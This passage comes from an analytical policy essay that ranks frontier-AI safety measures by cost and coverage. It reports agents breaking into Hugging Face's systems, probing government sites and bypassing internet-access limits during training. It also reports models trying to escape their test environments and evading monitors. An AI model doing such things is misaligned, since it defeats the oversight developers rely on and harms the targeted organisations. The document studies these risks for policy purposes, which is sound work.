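The companies structure these stages through their own safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that developers set thresholds for dangerous abilities, test whether a model has reached them, and add safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm. These thresholds concern what a model can do, unlike the legal thresholds based on compute. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, has separate capability levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

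The frameworks leave a lot to judgment. The developer decides when it has learned enough to end a stage, and a developer with competitors has a reason to decide early.

### Three releases in 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was the most cautious. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic claimed that the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic gave access to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing.

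The roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June 2, eight weeks after the launch, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That day, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 additional organizations from more than 15 countries. Many worked in fields that the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare.

Anthropic also made general access conditional on safeguards that reliably prevent people from misusing the model's cyber abilities. It wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had such safeguards yet. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the company continued to restrict access after the preview, limiting the later Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organizations.

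OpenAI moved faster with GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that the model reached the critical level.

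OpenAI also widened internal access in stages. Astra models had to pass behavioral tests and go through a period of restricted use before more staff could use them as coding agents, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The outside release began on September 3 with a limited set of organizations. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

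The tests before release gave mixed results. In one, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and watched whether they tried to break into the surrounding systems instead. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. It is less likely to reveal wrongdoing in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI released the model because it considered the safeguards sufficient overall. That judgment may well have been right, but OpenAI stood to gain from the release.

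Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 and gave it first to vetted cybersecurity experts. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach" (quoted in BOL News, *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*). The company wanted to use the early testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards. On October 13, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Consumers needed a paid subscription (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*, 2026).

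During the restricted stage, Argon found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. The flaw could have exposed sensitive personal information, and Google says earlier leading models had missed it. But Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) notes that Google did not say whether anyone had fixed the flaw.

| Model | First outside users | Next group | Time between them | Who waited longer |
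|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 partners, April 7 | About 150 more organizations, June 2 | 8 weeks | The public and most organizations |
| GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organizations, September 3 | Paying customers | Days, as planned | Most defenders who wanted its strongest cyber abilities |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted defenders and other partners, September 30 | Paying customers, October 13 | 13 days | Free users |

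A stage of a few days can reveal common problems but not rare ones. Suppose testers run 100,000 tasks and see no serious failure. By a standard statistical rule, the upper limit of the failure rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of trials, or 3 in 100,000. At that limit, 100 million public tasks a day would still produce 3,000 serious failures daily. OpenAI revised Astra's system card six days after release to explain that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in every setting.

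The calculation also depends on the testers resembling later users. Vetted testers mostly don't, because the developer picked them for being trustworthy. They can imitate criminals, but the developer can't tell from their behavior how many later users will be criminals.

### What waiting costs

None of the three companies gives a figure for lost revenue in these announcements. For a case like Argon's, we can use an invented level of demand to calculate a rough upper limit on sales lost during the delay. Google's introductory price was $10 per million output tokens. If customers would have bought a trillion output tokens a day, a 13-day delay would cost Google $130 million in sales. The true loss would be smaller, because some customers would use an older Google model and others would postpone their work. It would be larger if customers switched permanently to a competitor.

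Staged deployment also delays defenders who don't get early access. The initial Glasswing partners found about 200 serious flaws each in at most eight weeks. If the 150 organizations that joined in June had started in April and found flaws at the same rate, they would have found about 30,000 more by June. That estimate is probably far too high, because the first group included some of the world's largest software companies. Anthropic also reports that people now find flaws faster than they can check, disclose and fix them. Giving more organizations access in April might therefore have lengthened the queue of unfixed flaws more than it improved security.

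Waiting still does some harm despite the queue, because a hospital that knows about a flaw can disconnect the affected system even if no repair exists yet. Many defenders are also still waiting for access. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber abilities, but after the June expansion only about 200 organizations had them, or at most one in a thousand. This ratio understates the protection, because many partners maintain software that thousands of others use, so one repair can protect all of them.

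Staged deployment can't prevent harm that happens before release, as when OpenAI's agents, during testing in July 2026, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To prevent such harm, a developer has to restrict what the model can do during training and testing.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

The most thorough restriction is to keep a model from ever learning dangerous information. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data that had been automatically filtered to remove documents about biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by further training the models built on filtered data, using up to 300 million tokens of text about such threats.

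The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, did more than ten times worse. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities. Heim and Koessler put the cost of computation for a model at the European threshold at about $7 million. If filtering took the same share for that model, it would cost less than $70,000.

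That makes the burden of filtering look very small, but it doesn't account for people who need the missing knowledge for good purposes. A vaccine researcher may want help with the subjects that the filters removed, and a test of unrelated abilities doesn't measure what she loses. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information that someone supplied with a request. The models were small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from what remains, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

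Filters also make mistakes about which documents are dangerous. Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to reduce the effect of these mistakes by confining what a model learned from flagged documents to a small set of its parameters during training, then deleting those parameters. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did when the knowledge had been suppressed after training. Their models were even smaller, so the method is promising but not yet proven as a safeguard.

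Filtering training data suits biology better than computer security. A developer can remove a narrow set of documents about dangerous viruses and keep most medical knowledge. But a model has to recognize a security flaw to repair it, so removing the knowledge behind Mythos Preview's attacks would probably also have removed the ability used to find the 10,000 flaws.

### Refusing dangerous requests

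Developers more often leave the knowledge in and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They also add classifiers, smaller programs that block dangerous requests and answers. In OpenAI's tests with requests designed to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell by almost four-fifths. Because the tests used only such requests, they don't measure how often ordinary users get dangerous help.

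Safeguards have a downside when they refuse harmless requests. Anthropic measured this for a set of classifiers aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the system raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million requests, and needed 23.7% more computation to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a later version that used much less computation and refused only 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 requests per million in total.

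Whether 500 refusals are too many depends on how many dangerous requests there are. Suppose ten of the million are dangerous and the classifiers stop nine of them. If all 500 refusals are mistakes and each costs a user $20 in lost time, the mistakes cost $10,000. Ignoring the cost of running them, the classifiers are worth having if each dangerous request they stop would have caused more than about $1,100 in expected harm. That threshold seems low for a request that might help someone make a biological weapon, but it may not be for one that might help someone deface a website.

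Cybersecurity is again the harder field, because attackers and defenders make much the same requests. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. The safeguards can slow or stop defensive security work, and sometimes work with no obvious connection to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task a company runs through OpenAI's API stops. OpenAI does not report how often these interruptions happen.

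OpenAI does report that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests on sensitive topics. Both statements can be true, because that result concerns the model's own answers, while the friction comes partly from the monitoring around it. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra in which the model operates tools, "with significant compute cost", but hasn't said how much compute this takes.

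Developers can reduce the burden on most users by varying how strict the restrictions are. OpenAI, for example, refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. Some people will be put in the high-risk group by mistake, though, and security researchers probably look more suspicious than most users.

### Reserving abilities for vetted users

A developer can also offer two versions of the same model. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide, reports that Anthropic does this with Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which has been open to the public since September 1. Fable declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to another Claude model. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted defenders and researchers. OpenAI likewise reserved Astra's most advanced cyber abilities for a small group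 of testers and planned to add more defenders later. Google released a version of Argon without cyber guardrails to trusted defenders and its own teams.

Restricting a dangerous capability to some users differs from staged deployment because the restriction can continue after the public gets the model. It also wastes less than refusing everyone, since some of the people with the best use for the capability can still use it.

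The burden shifts to vetting. Under Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks the background of each organization that applies. Members may use the cyber models only for defense and research. They must secure their accounts, limit access to their security staff, and track what those employees do, and they can't share or resell access. A bank can easily meet these terms, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software may have no security staff, even though that volunteer might need the help most.

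Applicants also have to go through a Google Cloud account team, which adds a step for organizations that buy their computing elsewhere. A company that selects defenders for the whole of society has commercial reasons to start with its customers. None of this proves that Google chooses its partners badly, but nobody outside the company has measured how many suitable defenders it turns away.

Reserved access can also disappear suddenly. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, under export controls, to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations with the government's approval. A hospital or power company that relied on such a model for its defenses would have been less safe in the meantime, so the risk of interruption is one of this precaution's drawbacks.

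### Halting a training run

The most drastic restriction is to stop training. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand its monitoring and raise the standard of behavior it required from its models. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for future Astra versions longer, and restarted the main one on August 28. On September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

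A second pause followed in September. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, connected it with summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced it to an agent that got past limits on its internet access during a training run on September 20. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training and testing of its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

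OpenAI has not published the cost of either pause. Suppose a two-week pause leaves idle 100,000 processors that would each rent for $2 an hour. The lost computation is worth 100,000 × $2 × 24 × 14, or about $67 million. In practice, a developer would move many of the processors to other work, such as running models for its customers. The larger loss is probably the revenue and useful work forgone while the next model is delayed.

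A pause almost certainly prevents a model from breaking into anything, because nobody is training or running it. That protection ends when training resumes, so any lasting benefit has to come from what the developer changes during the pause. Astra had good results after the August pause, but OpenAI had also changed how it trained the model, starting with the earliest stage, so those results don't show that the pause worked. Separating the effects would require a similar model trained without the pause, and developers are unlikely to train one for that purpose.

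The two pauses also had different stated end conditions. A fixed two-week pause limits the delay but may end before the developer has solved the problem. A pause that lasts until the developer is confident avoids this, but nobody outside the company can tell what would make it confident. A developer could avoid both weaknesses by publishing, at the start of a pause, the tests its systems must pass before training resumes.

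### How much harm the measures avert

The costs are poorly documented, and the benefits are even harder to measure. If a refusal stops an attack, nobody can observe what the attacker would otherwise have done. But researchers can test whether AI helps people do the things developers want to prevent.

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the one randomized trial of this kind in a real biology laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks that stood in for the skills needed to produce a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

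The trial had too few successes to show that refusing such requests would have prevented nothing, even though the models gave no measurable help. Four of 77 people succeeded with AI, and 5 of 76 succeeded without it. The margin of error on the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate.

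Hong and colleagues also looked at the individual tasks, where more people succeeded. The AI group did better on four of the five. The researchers pooled the data and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The value of a restriction depends heavily on where the true effect falls in that range. Suppose that without AI there is a 0.1% chance each year of a biological attack by novices that does $100 billion in damage, and that AI's effect on laboratory tasks carries over to attacks. If AI multiplies the chance by 1.4, a restriction that removed the whole effect would prevent $40 million in expected harm a year. At the top of the range, it would prevent $162 million. At the bottom, AI would make an attack less likely, so the restriction would prevent no harm. The probability and damage figures are invented,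 and it is a large assumption that the laboratory effect carries over to attacks, so a government should not treat any of these results as an estimate.

The trial is even weaker evidence about current models. The participants used models from mid-2025, and Anthropic has reported gains in biology for both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. A newer model might give better advice when an experiment fails, which is when a novice most needs help, though better scores on written tests may not help a novice who lacks hands-on skills. Nobody has published a similar trial with models from 2026. The result also applies only to novices, and someone with laboratory training might gain more or less from the same advice.

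The evidence that the models have dangerous abilities is much stronger for cyberattacks. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Mythos Preview's partners found thousands of flaws. Neither result shows how many attacks the restrictions have prevented. Criminals might never have found most of those flaws, and a flaw that defenders have found but not repaired still leaves people exposed.

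Based on tests it ran after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI believes that the safeguards it already used for public versions of its models would have prevented the incident. This is the company's assessment of its own safeguards. If it is correct, the least burdensome way to prevent the break-in would have been to use those safeguards during testing as well.

### The time limit set by open models

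These benefits depend on attackers not having another model that is just as good. Some companies publish their models' parameters, so anyone can download a model, run it privately and retrain it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that such open models trail the best closed ones by a matter of months. Once an open model catches up with a restricted one, criminals can use the open model instead, and staged release and refusals of the restricted model will not stop them.

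Anthropic planned Project Glasswing with this in mind. In June it expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. If that forecast is right, the first partners, who started in April, would have a head start of roughly 8 to 14 months and those who joined in June would have 6 to 12, while organizations that have to wait for general access may have none.

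The head start protects people only if defenders finish their repairs in time. If a company needs a month to check a flaw and five more to get the repair to all its customers, a flaw it finds in the first month is fixed before even the earlier date, but one it finds in the seventh month may not be. Faster repairs can therefore add as much protection as a longer restricted stage, without keeping the model from anyone.

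How long a restriction remains worthwhile depends partly on how soon open models catch up. While a closed model is well ahead, refusing a dangerous request may deny an attacker something he can't get elsewhere. Once open models reach the same level, the refusal still inconveniences security researchers, but an attacker can switch to an open model. The developer could then relax its rules for abilities that open models also have and keep them for the stronger abilities of its newest model.

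Removing knowledge from training data is the exception, because the model still lacks that knowledge after someone downloads it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore designed their experiment for open models. Even so, the method protects the public only if every developer of a capable open model uses it, since an attacker needs just one model that has the knowledge.

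## How the requirement would rank the three AI measures

Refusals do nothing against someone who steals a model, and a slow release doesn't prevent a laboratory accident. Governments and developers therefore need to combine measures, and Steel's efficiency requirement should help them find the least costly combination that gives enough protection.

Nobody seems to have published a ranking of these three measures under Steel's requirement. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, argues that governments may regulate AI before they have conclusive evidence. It relies on Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which applies to dangers whose probabilities are unknown. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* uses decision theory to reconcile weak forms of the two principles and to support regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under supervision.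 *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the think tank AEI, objects to the whole precautionary approach and recommends rules for particular applications instead. The ranking below is therefore a new application of Steel's account, and he might not accept it.

### A comparison that holds at different probabilities

The nearest published work, economist Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), models a company that initially puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. The company can expand safety research by taking computing power from customers, which reduces their service, or from capability research, which delays better models. Gan measures both effects in lost customer services.

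The model covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received then. In the main case, taking the computing power from customers is the less costly choice, especially early on. The best plan of this kind lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and the same approach lowers a 25% chance to 14%.

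In both cases the plan removes about 49% of the cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period. The overall probability affects how much safety research is worth, but not which source of computing power is cheaper. For much the same reason, the town's pipe ranked above the treatment plant at any probability.

The ranking depends much more on the costs. With the same limit on lost services, capability research becomes the less costly source once it uses more than 64% of the company's computing power. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computation in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal work, so the research share could still be below 64%.

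Gan also has to assume how danger grows with capability and how well safety research works. Nobody knows the second, so Gan lists 13 possibilities for it and uses minimax regret to choose a fixed division of computing power. In the ten where safety research doesn't also make models more capable, the chosen division is within 0.15 percentage points of the best one considered. In the other three, the gap can reach 5.9 points in the main case.

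Gan seeks the most safety within a limit on cost, whereas the fixed-target reading of Steel's requirement calls for the least costly way to reach a set level of safety. Both require knowing roughly what each measure protects against.

### One version of the principle for frontier AI

A government could fill in Steel's three blanks like this:

- Harm: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, as in the state laws.
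- Knowledge: a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an AI model could cause such an incident or help someone cause it.
- Remedy: at least one adequate barrier against each plausible route to the harm. A barrier is adequate if it works in realistic tests and the developer has fixed every known way around it that could lead to harm on this scale.

This target is weaker than the town council's because the council could block both of the solvent's routes completely, while no AI safeguard is that certain to work.

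Reporting duties can hardly fail the consistency test by causing a disaster, but badly placed duties can make models less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it. In one example, they reach a safety level of 0.5 without regulation, but a legal minimum of 0.49 for the specialist alone lowers that level. Compute thresholds avoid this problem because they place duties on the company that builds the general model.

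Staged deployment and capability restrictions could fail the test if they keep a useful tool from defenders. A hospital that can't find a flaw before criminals do could plausibly suffer serious harm. Both pass if defenders of important systems get access early, as in Project Glasswing.

Halting training is the hardest case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warns that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. If a long halt by American companies could plausibly let a more reckless developer take the lead and cause a disaster, this version of the principle would recommend both for and against the halt. A short halt, or one that rivals join, would pass.

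Amodei also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a long halt might lead to a great many deaths. Those deaths would not occur in a single incident, so under the state laws' definition they would not disqualify the halt and would count only as part of its cost. This result is odd, and a government that adopted the definition should at least include those deaths when it compares costs.

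### What each measure covers

The table applies the evidence on each measure to four threats. Costs marked with an asterisk come from the earlier calculations with invented figures.

| Measure | Misuse by customers | Theft of the model | Harm during internal use | Misuse of open models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold without duties | No | No | No | No | Counting and notification |
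| Compute threshold with the European duties | Partly | Yes, if security is good | Partly | Partly | No published figure |
| Staged deployment | Partly | No | If the stages start inside the company | Only until release | At most $130 million in sales for a 13-day delay*, and defenders wait |
| Refusals and classifiers | Partly | No | If the developer uses them in testing | No | 0.05% of requests refused in one system, plus computation |
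| Abilities reserved for vetted users | Mostly | No | No | No | Vetting, and some defenders left out |
| Filtering of training data | For biology | For biology | No | For biology, if every developer does it | Under 1% of training computation, and less help for researchers |
| Halt to training | Future models only | Future models only | Yes, while it lasts | Future models only | $67 million for two weeks of idle processors*, and delayed benefits |

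Dominance settles only a few comparisons. Having no threshold dominates having a threshold without duties, because a threshold without duties costs a little and protects nobody. A threshold therefore has to be ranked together with the duties it triggers. Giving vetted defenders access to a dangerous ability also dominates keeping it from everyone, provided vetting never lets a criminal in and costs less than the defenders' work is worth. In every other comparison, each measure in the table either protects better against some threat or costs less.

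### The order for each threat

Refusals and classifiers come first for preventing misuse by customers because they burden most users very little. But they don't yet meet the standard for the strongest cyber abilities. Astra still let through 8.5% of the requests designed to get around its restrictions. A developer that can't close such gaps should reserve the dangerous abilities for vetted users and give everyone else the rest of the model. Staged deployment should accompany these restrictions because it lets the developer find their weaknesses while few people can exploit them. Halting all training would be a very burdensome response to the same threat, and people could still misuse existing models.

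The ranking is different for theft. A thief can run the model without its classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing, so the security duties that a threshold triggers come first. Filtering adds some protection because a stolen model still lacks the biological knowledge. A developer that can't secure a dangerous model may have to avoid training it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly notes that when protection against theft is weak, spending longer at lower levels of capability limits what competitors can steal.

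For harm during internal use, the developer should start by testing the model under its public safeguards and expanding staff access in steps. Another measure, proposed by AI Futures Project, would let companies use an AI for AI research only once perhaps nine months had passed since it finished training. The public would then probably get a model before its developer could use it for that research, whereas staged deployment usually starts with the developer's own staff. A developer could still do both by having staff test the model first, then releasing it to customers, and only then letting researchers use it to build its successor.

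For open models, filtering ranks first because a model still lacks the knowledge filtered out of its training data after someone downloads it. The law would have to require every capable developer to filter, so a compute threshold could be useful here, although it would miss dangerous models trained with little computation. Filtering doesn't help much against cyberattacks, and neither does any other low-cost measure in the table once the model is public, so the developer might have to keep the model closed.

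Efficiency has to apply to whole combinations of measures, because the cheapest measure for each threat isn't always part of the cheapest combination. Suppose classifiers would cost $3 million and deal with customers who want biological weapons, while extra security would cost another $3 million and deal with thieves who want them. If filtering would deal with both groups for $5 million, including the value of the help that researchers lose, the developer should filter, even though each of the other measures is cheaper against its own threat.

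### When a halt moves up the order

A broad halt usually ranks last because narrower measures address the same threats for less money. It moves up when those measures fail. Suppose companies are worried that AI agents will escape during testing and take over a large part of the internet. Amodei fears this could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so assume the harm is $300 billion. Suppose also, using invented figures, that better testing safeguards would cost $100 million and a six-month industry-wide halt would cost $20 billion.

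The table gives the losses in billions of dollars. It assumes that companies use the halt to remove the danger.

| Option | No danger | Danger that safeguards would stop | Danger that only a halt would stop | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 299.9 |
| Safeguards | 0.1 | 0.1 | 300.1 | 300.1 | 280.1 |
| Six-month halt | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

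Maximin and minimax regret both favor the halt at any price up to about $150 billion. If there might also be a danger that neither measure would stop, the companies would reject both measures under maximin, just as the council rejected the filter when no substitute was available, but minimax regret would still favor the halt.

The halt costs $19.9 billion more than the safeguards. Dividing this by $300 billion gives a break-even probability of about 6.6% for a danger that only the halt would stop. If the halt would remove the danger only half the time, the break-even probability doubles to about 13%. In one of its examples, AI Futures Project uses a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if AI development proceeds at full speed. Anyone who believes that estimate would easily accept the halt's extra cost, while someone who puts the chance at 1% would reject it.

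Under the version of the principle stated earlier, the companies need to know whether a plausible way past the safeguards remains unfixed, but they don't need to settle that disagreement. When an OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access in September 2026, for example, efficiency favored stopping the affected training run first and halting other work only where the same weakness could cause harm on the stated scale. Whether OpenAI's wider pause was efficient depends on how many of its systems had that weakness.

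AI Futures Project gives another reason to start with narrow measures. If a company catches a model trying to align its successor to itself, slowing down probably helps, but it needs to withdraw that model until it has a good remedy.

### How the order changes on rival views

Under the lexical rule, a halt would probably move from last place to first, because its costs would not count against it unless they were catastrophic. But if halting also made a reckless rival more likely to cause a catastrophe, the government would have to judge which danger was greater, even if it refused to consider cost.

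Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project holds a similar view. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), his primary goal is to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China was determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. He makes this exception because he thinks losing the race would also be dangerous, not because the pause would be expensive.

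A cost-benefit analyst would ask how much each measure lowers the chance of harm. Filtering at the European threshold would cost less than $70,000 in computation, so it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a $1 billion incident by 0.007 percentage points, leaving aside what researchers lose. A 13-day delay that cost $130 million would have to lower that chance by 13 points. The same delay would have to lower the chance of a $300 billion disaster by only about 0.04 points. The $20 billion halt would cost more than it saved if it prevented only a $1 billion incident.

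Steel's requirement could still lead a government to impose that halt, if the incident had a plausible mechanism and no cheaper measure gave an adequate barrier. This is the problem of the $200 million substitute on a larger scale. The government could avoid this problem by setting a stricter harm condition for halts, such as damage above $100 billion, than for filters and classifiers. But it would then be using cost to choose its level of protection, and the efficiency requirement includes no method for doing that.

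### Whether expert opinion can replace probabilities

If nobody can measure how much a safeguard reduces risk, a government might ask experts which safeguards they think work. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts, out of 303 invited. These experts worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The survey covered 27 measures and four kinds of risk, and at least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible.

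For each measure, the table gives the share of respondents who agreed that it would effectively reduce risk. Each range runs from the kind of risk with the least agreement to the kind with the most.

| Measure | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |
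| Filtering of dangerous requests and answers | 51–84% |
| Outside limits on risk or capability that trigger a halt | 51–78% |

Uuk and colleagues included all five among their eight priority measures. The survey also covered staged deployment, restrictions on risky abilities such as carrying out long tasks independently, and registration of large training runs, but none of these made the list. The results therefore give some support to refusals and to the duties that thresholds trigger, and less to staged deployment.

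The survey results are weak evidence for ranking the measures. Only 7.9% of those who answered worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited. The experts also had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. An audit that only checks paperwork might do much worse than the one the experts imagined. The survey also dates from 2024, when AI agents were far less capable.

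A bigger problem is that the share of experts who call a safeguard effective doesn't measure how much it helps. Suppose all 100 experts think one safeguard would prevent 20% of serious incidents and call that effective. Sixty think another would prevent 90%, and forty think it would prevent none. The first gets 100% agreement and the second only 60%, but the average estimate is 20% for the first and 54% for the second.

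Rating measures singly also doesn't show how much each adds to the others. Uuk and colleagues partly addressed this by asking each expert for the ten measures they considered most effective in combination. A ban on high-stakes uses ranked higher in those combinations than alone, and access for vetted researchers ranked lower. Nearly two-thirds of the experts included independent audits in their ten.

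In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries took part in a Delphi study, a survey that repeats its questions over several rounds. The 214 who completed all three rounds estimated the probability of different levels of harm over five years under two scenarios. A regulator could use such estimates in a break-even calculation, but she would also need to know how much a given safeguard would lower the risk. The estimates may also have little basis, even if many experts agree on them.

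Expert rankings can replace probabilities when the better safeguard is also the cheaper one. They can also help a government decide whether a route to harm is plausible or a barrier adequate. But the government can't use them to decide whether to spend an extra $20 billion on a halt, because that depends on how much safer the halt would make people, not just on whether it would make them safer than another measure would.

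### What slowing down would cost

The dispute over slowing AI development is largely about the size of that cost. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development. In September, Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make them safer.

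He assumes the slowdown would sacrifice little. Companies would keep training models, and progress would "still seem fast". He thinks that if they coordinated, they would keep both their commercial advantage and the American lead. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, makes a similar assumption. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes him as saying he has in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's.

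But if AI could cure most major diseases within a decade, even a short delay might lead to many deaths. Suppose a year's delay would lead to a million deaths that new treatments would have prevented. Counting lives alone, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered by more than 1 in 8,000 the chance of an event that killed all eight billion people, but not if it only prevented an accident that killed a few hundred. So Amodei's hopes for medicine are compatible with his call for a slowdown only if the disaster he wants to prevent is very large.

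Opponents expect a slowdown to do much more harm. President Trump rejected one, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If the leading country gains a lasting advantage, losing a few months could do far more harm than a company's missed sales. Alberto also quotes China's *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. That reaction makes it less likely that China would slow down too, and therefore that a slowdown would do as little harm as Amodei hopes. Amodei wants to protect the American lead with limits on chip exports and stronger measures against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures have drawbacks too.

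Others worry about who would bear the burden of a slowdown. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* describes a divide between those who want governments to police AI and those who think this would crush competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that preserved the current order would hurt the leader less than its rivals. That is a good reason not to let the leader set the terms, but it doesn't show that a slowdown would be too costly for society.

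Companies could also reduce the cost by using their processors for other work. AI Futures Project suggests requiring them to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results. Raising the customers' share to 100% would halt frontier model training while companies kept earning revenue from existing models. The main drawback would then be the wait for better models.

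*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It instead proposed a waiting period during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The waiting period would last 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic would try a 14-day version.

Lifland used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time such measures would gain. The estimates are medians from wide ranges. The two rows on waiting periods use full automation of AI research as the milestone.

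| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks |
| Starting one large training run six weeks late while other research continues | 2–3 days until dangerous abilities arrive |

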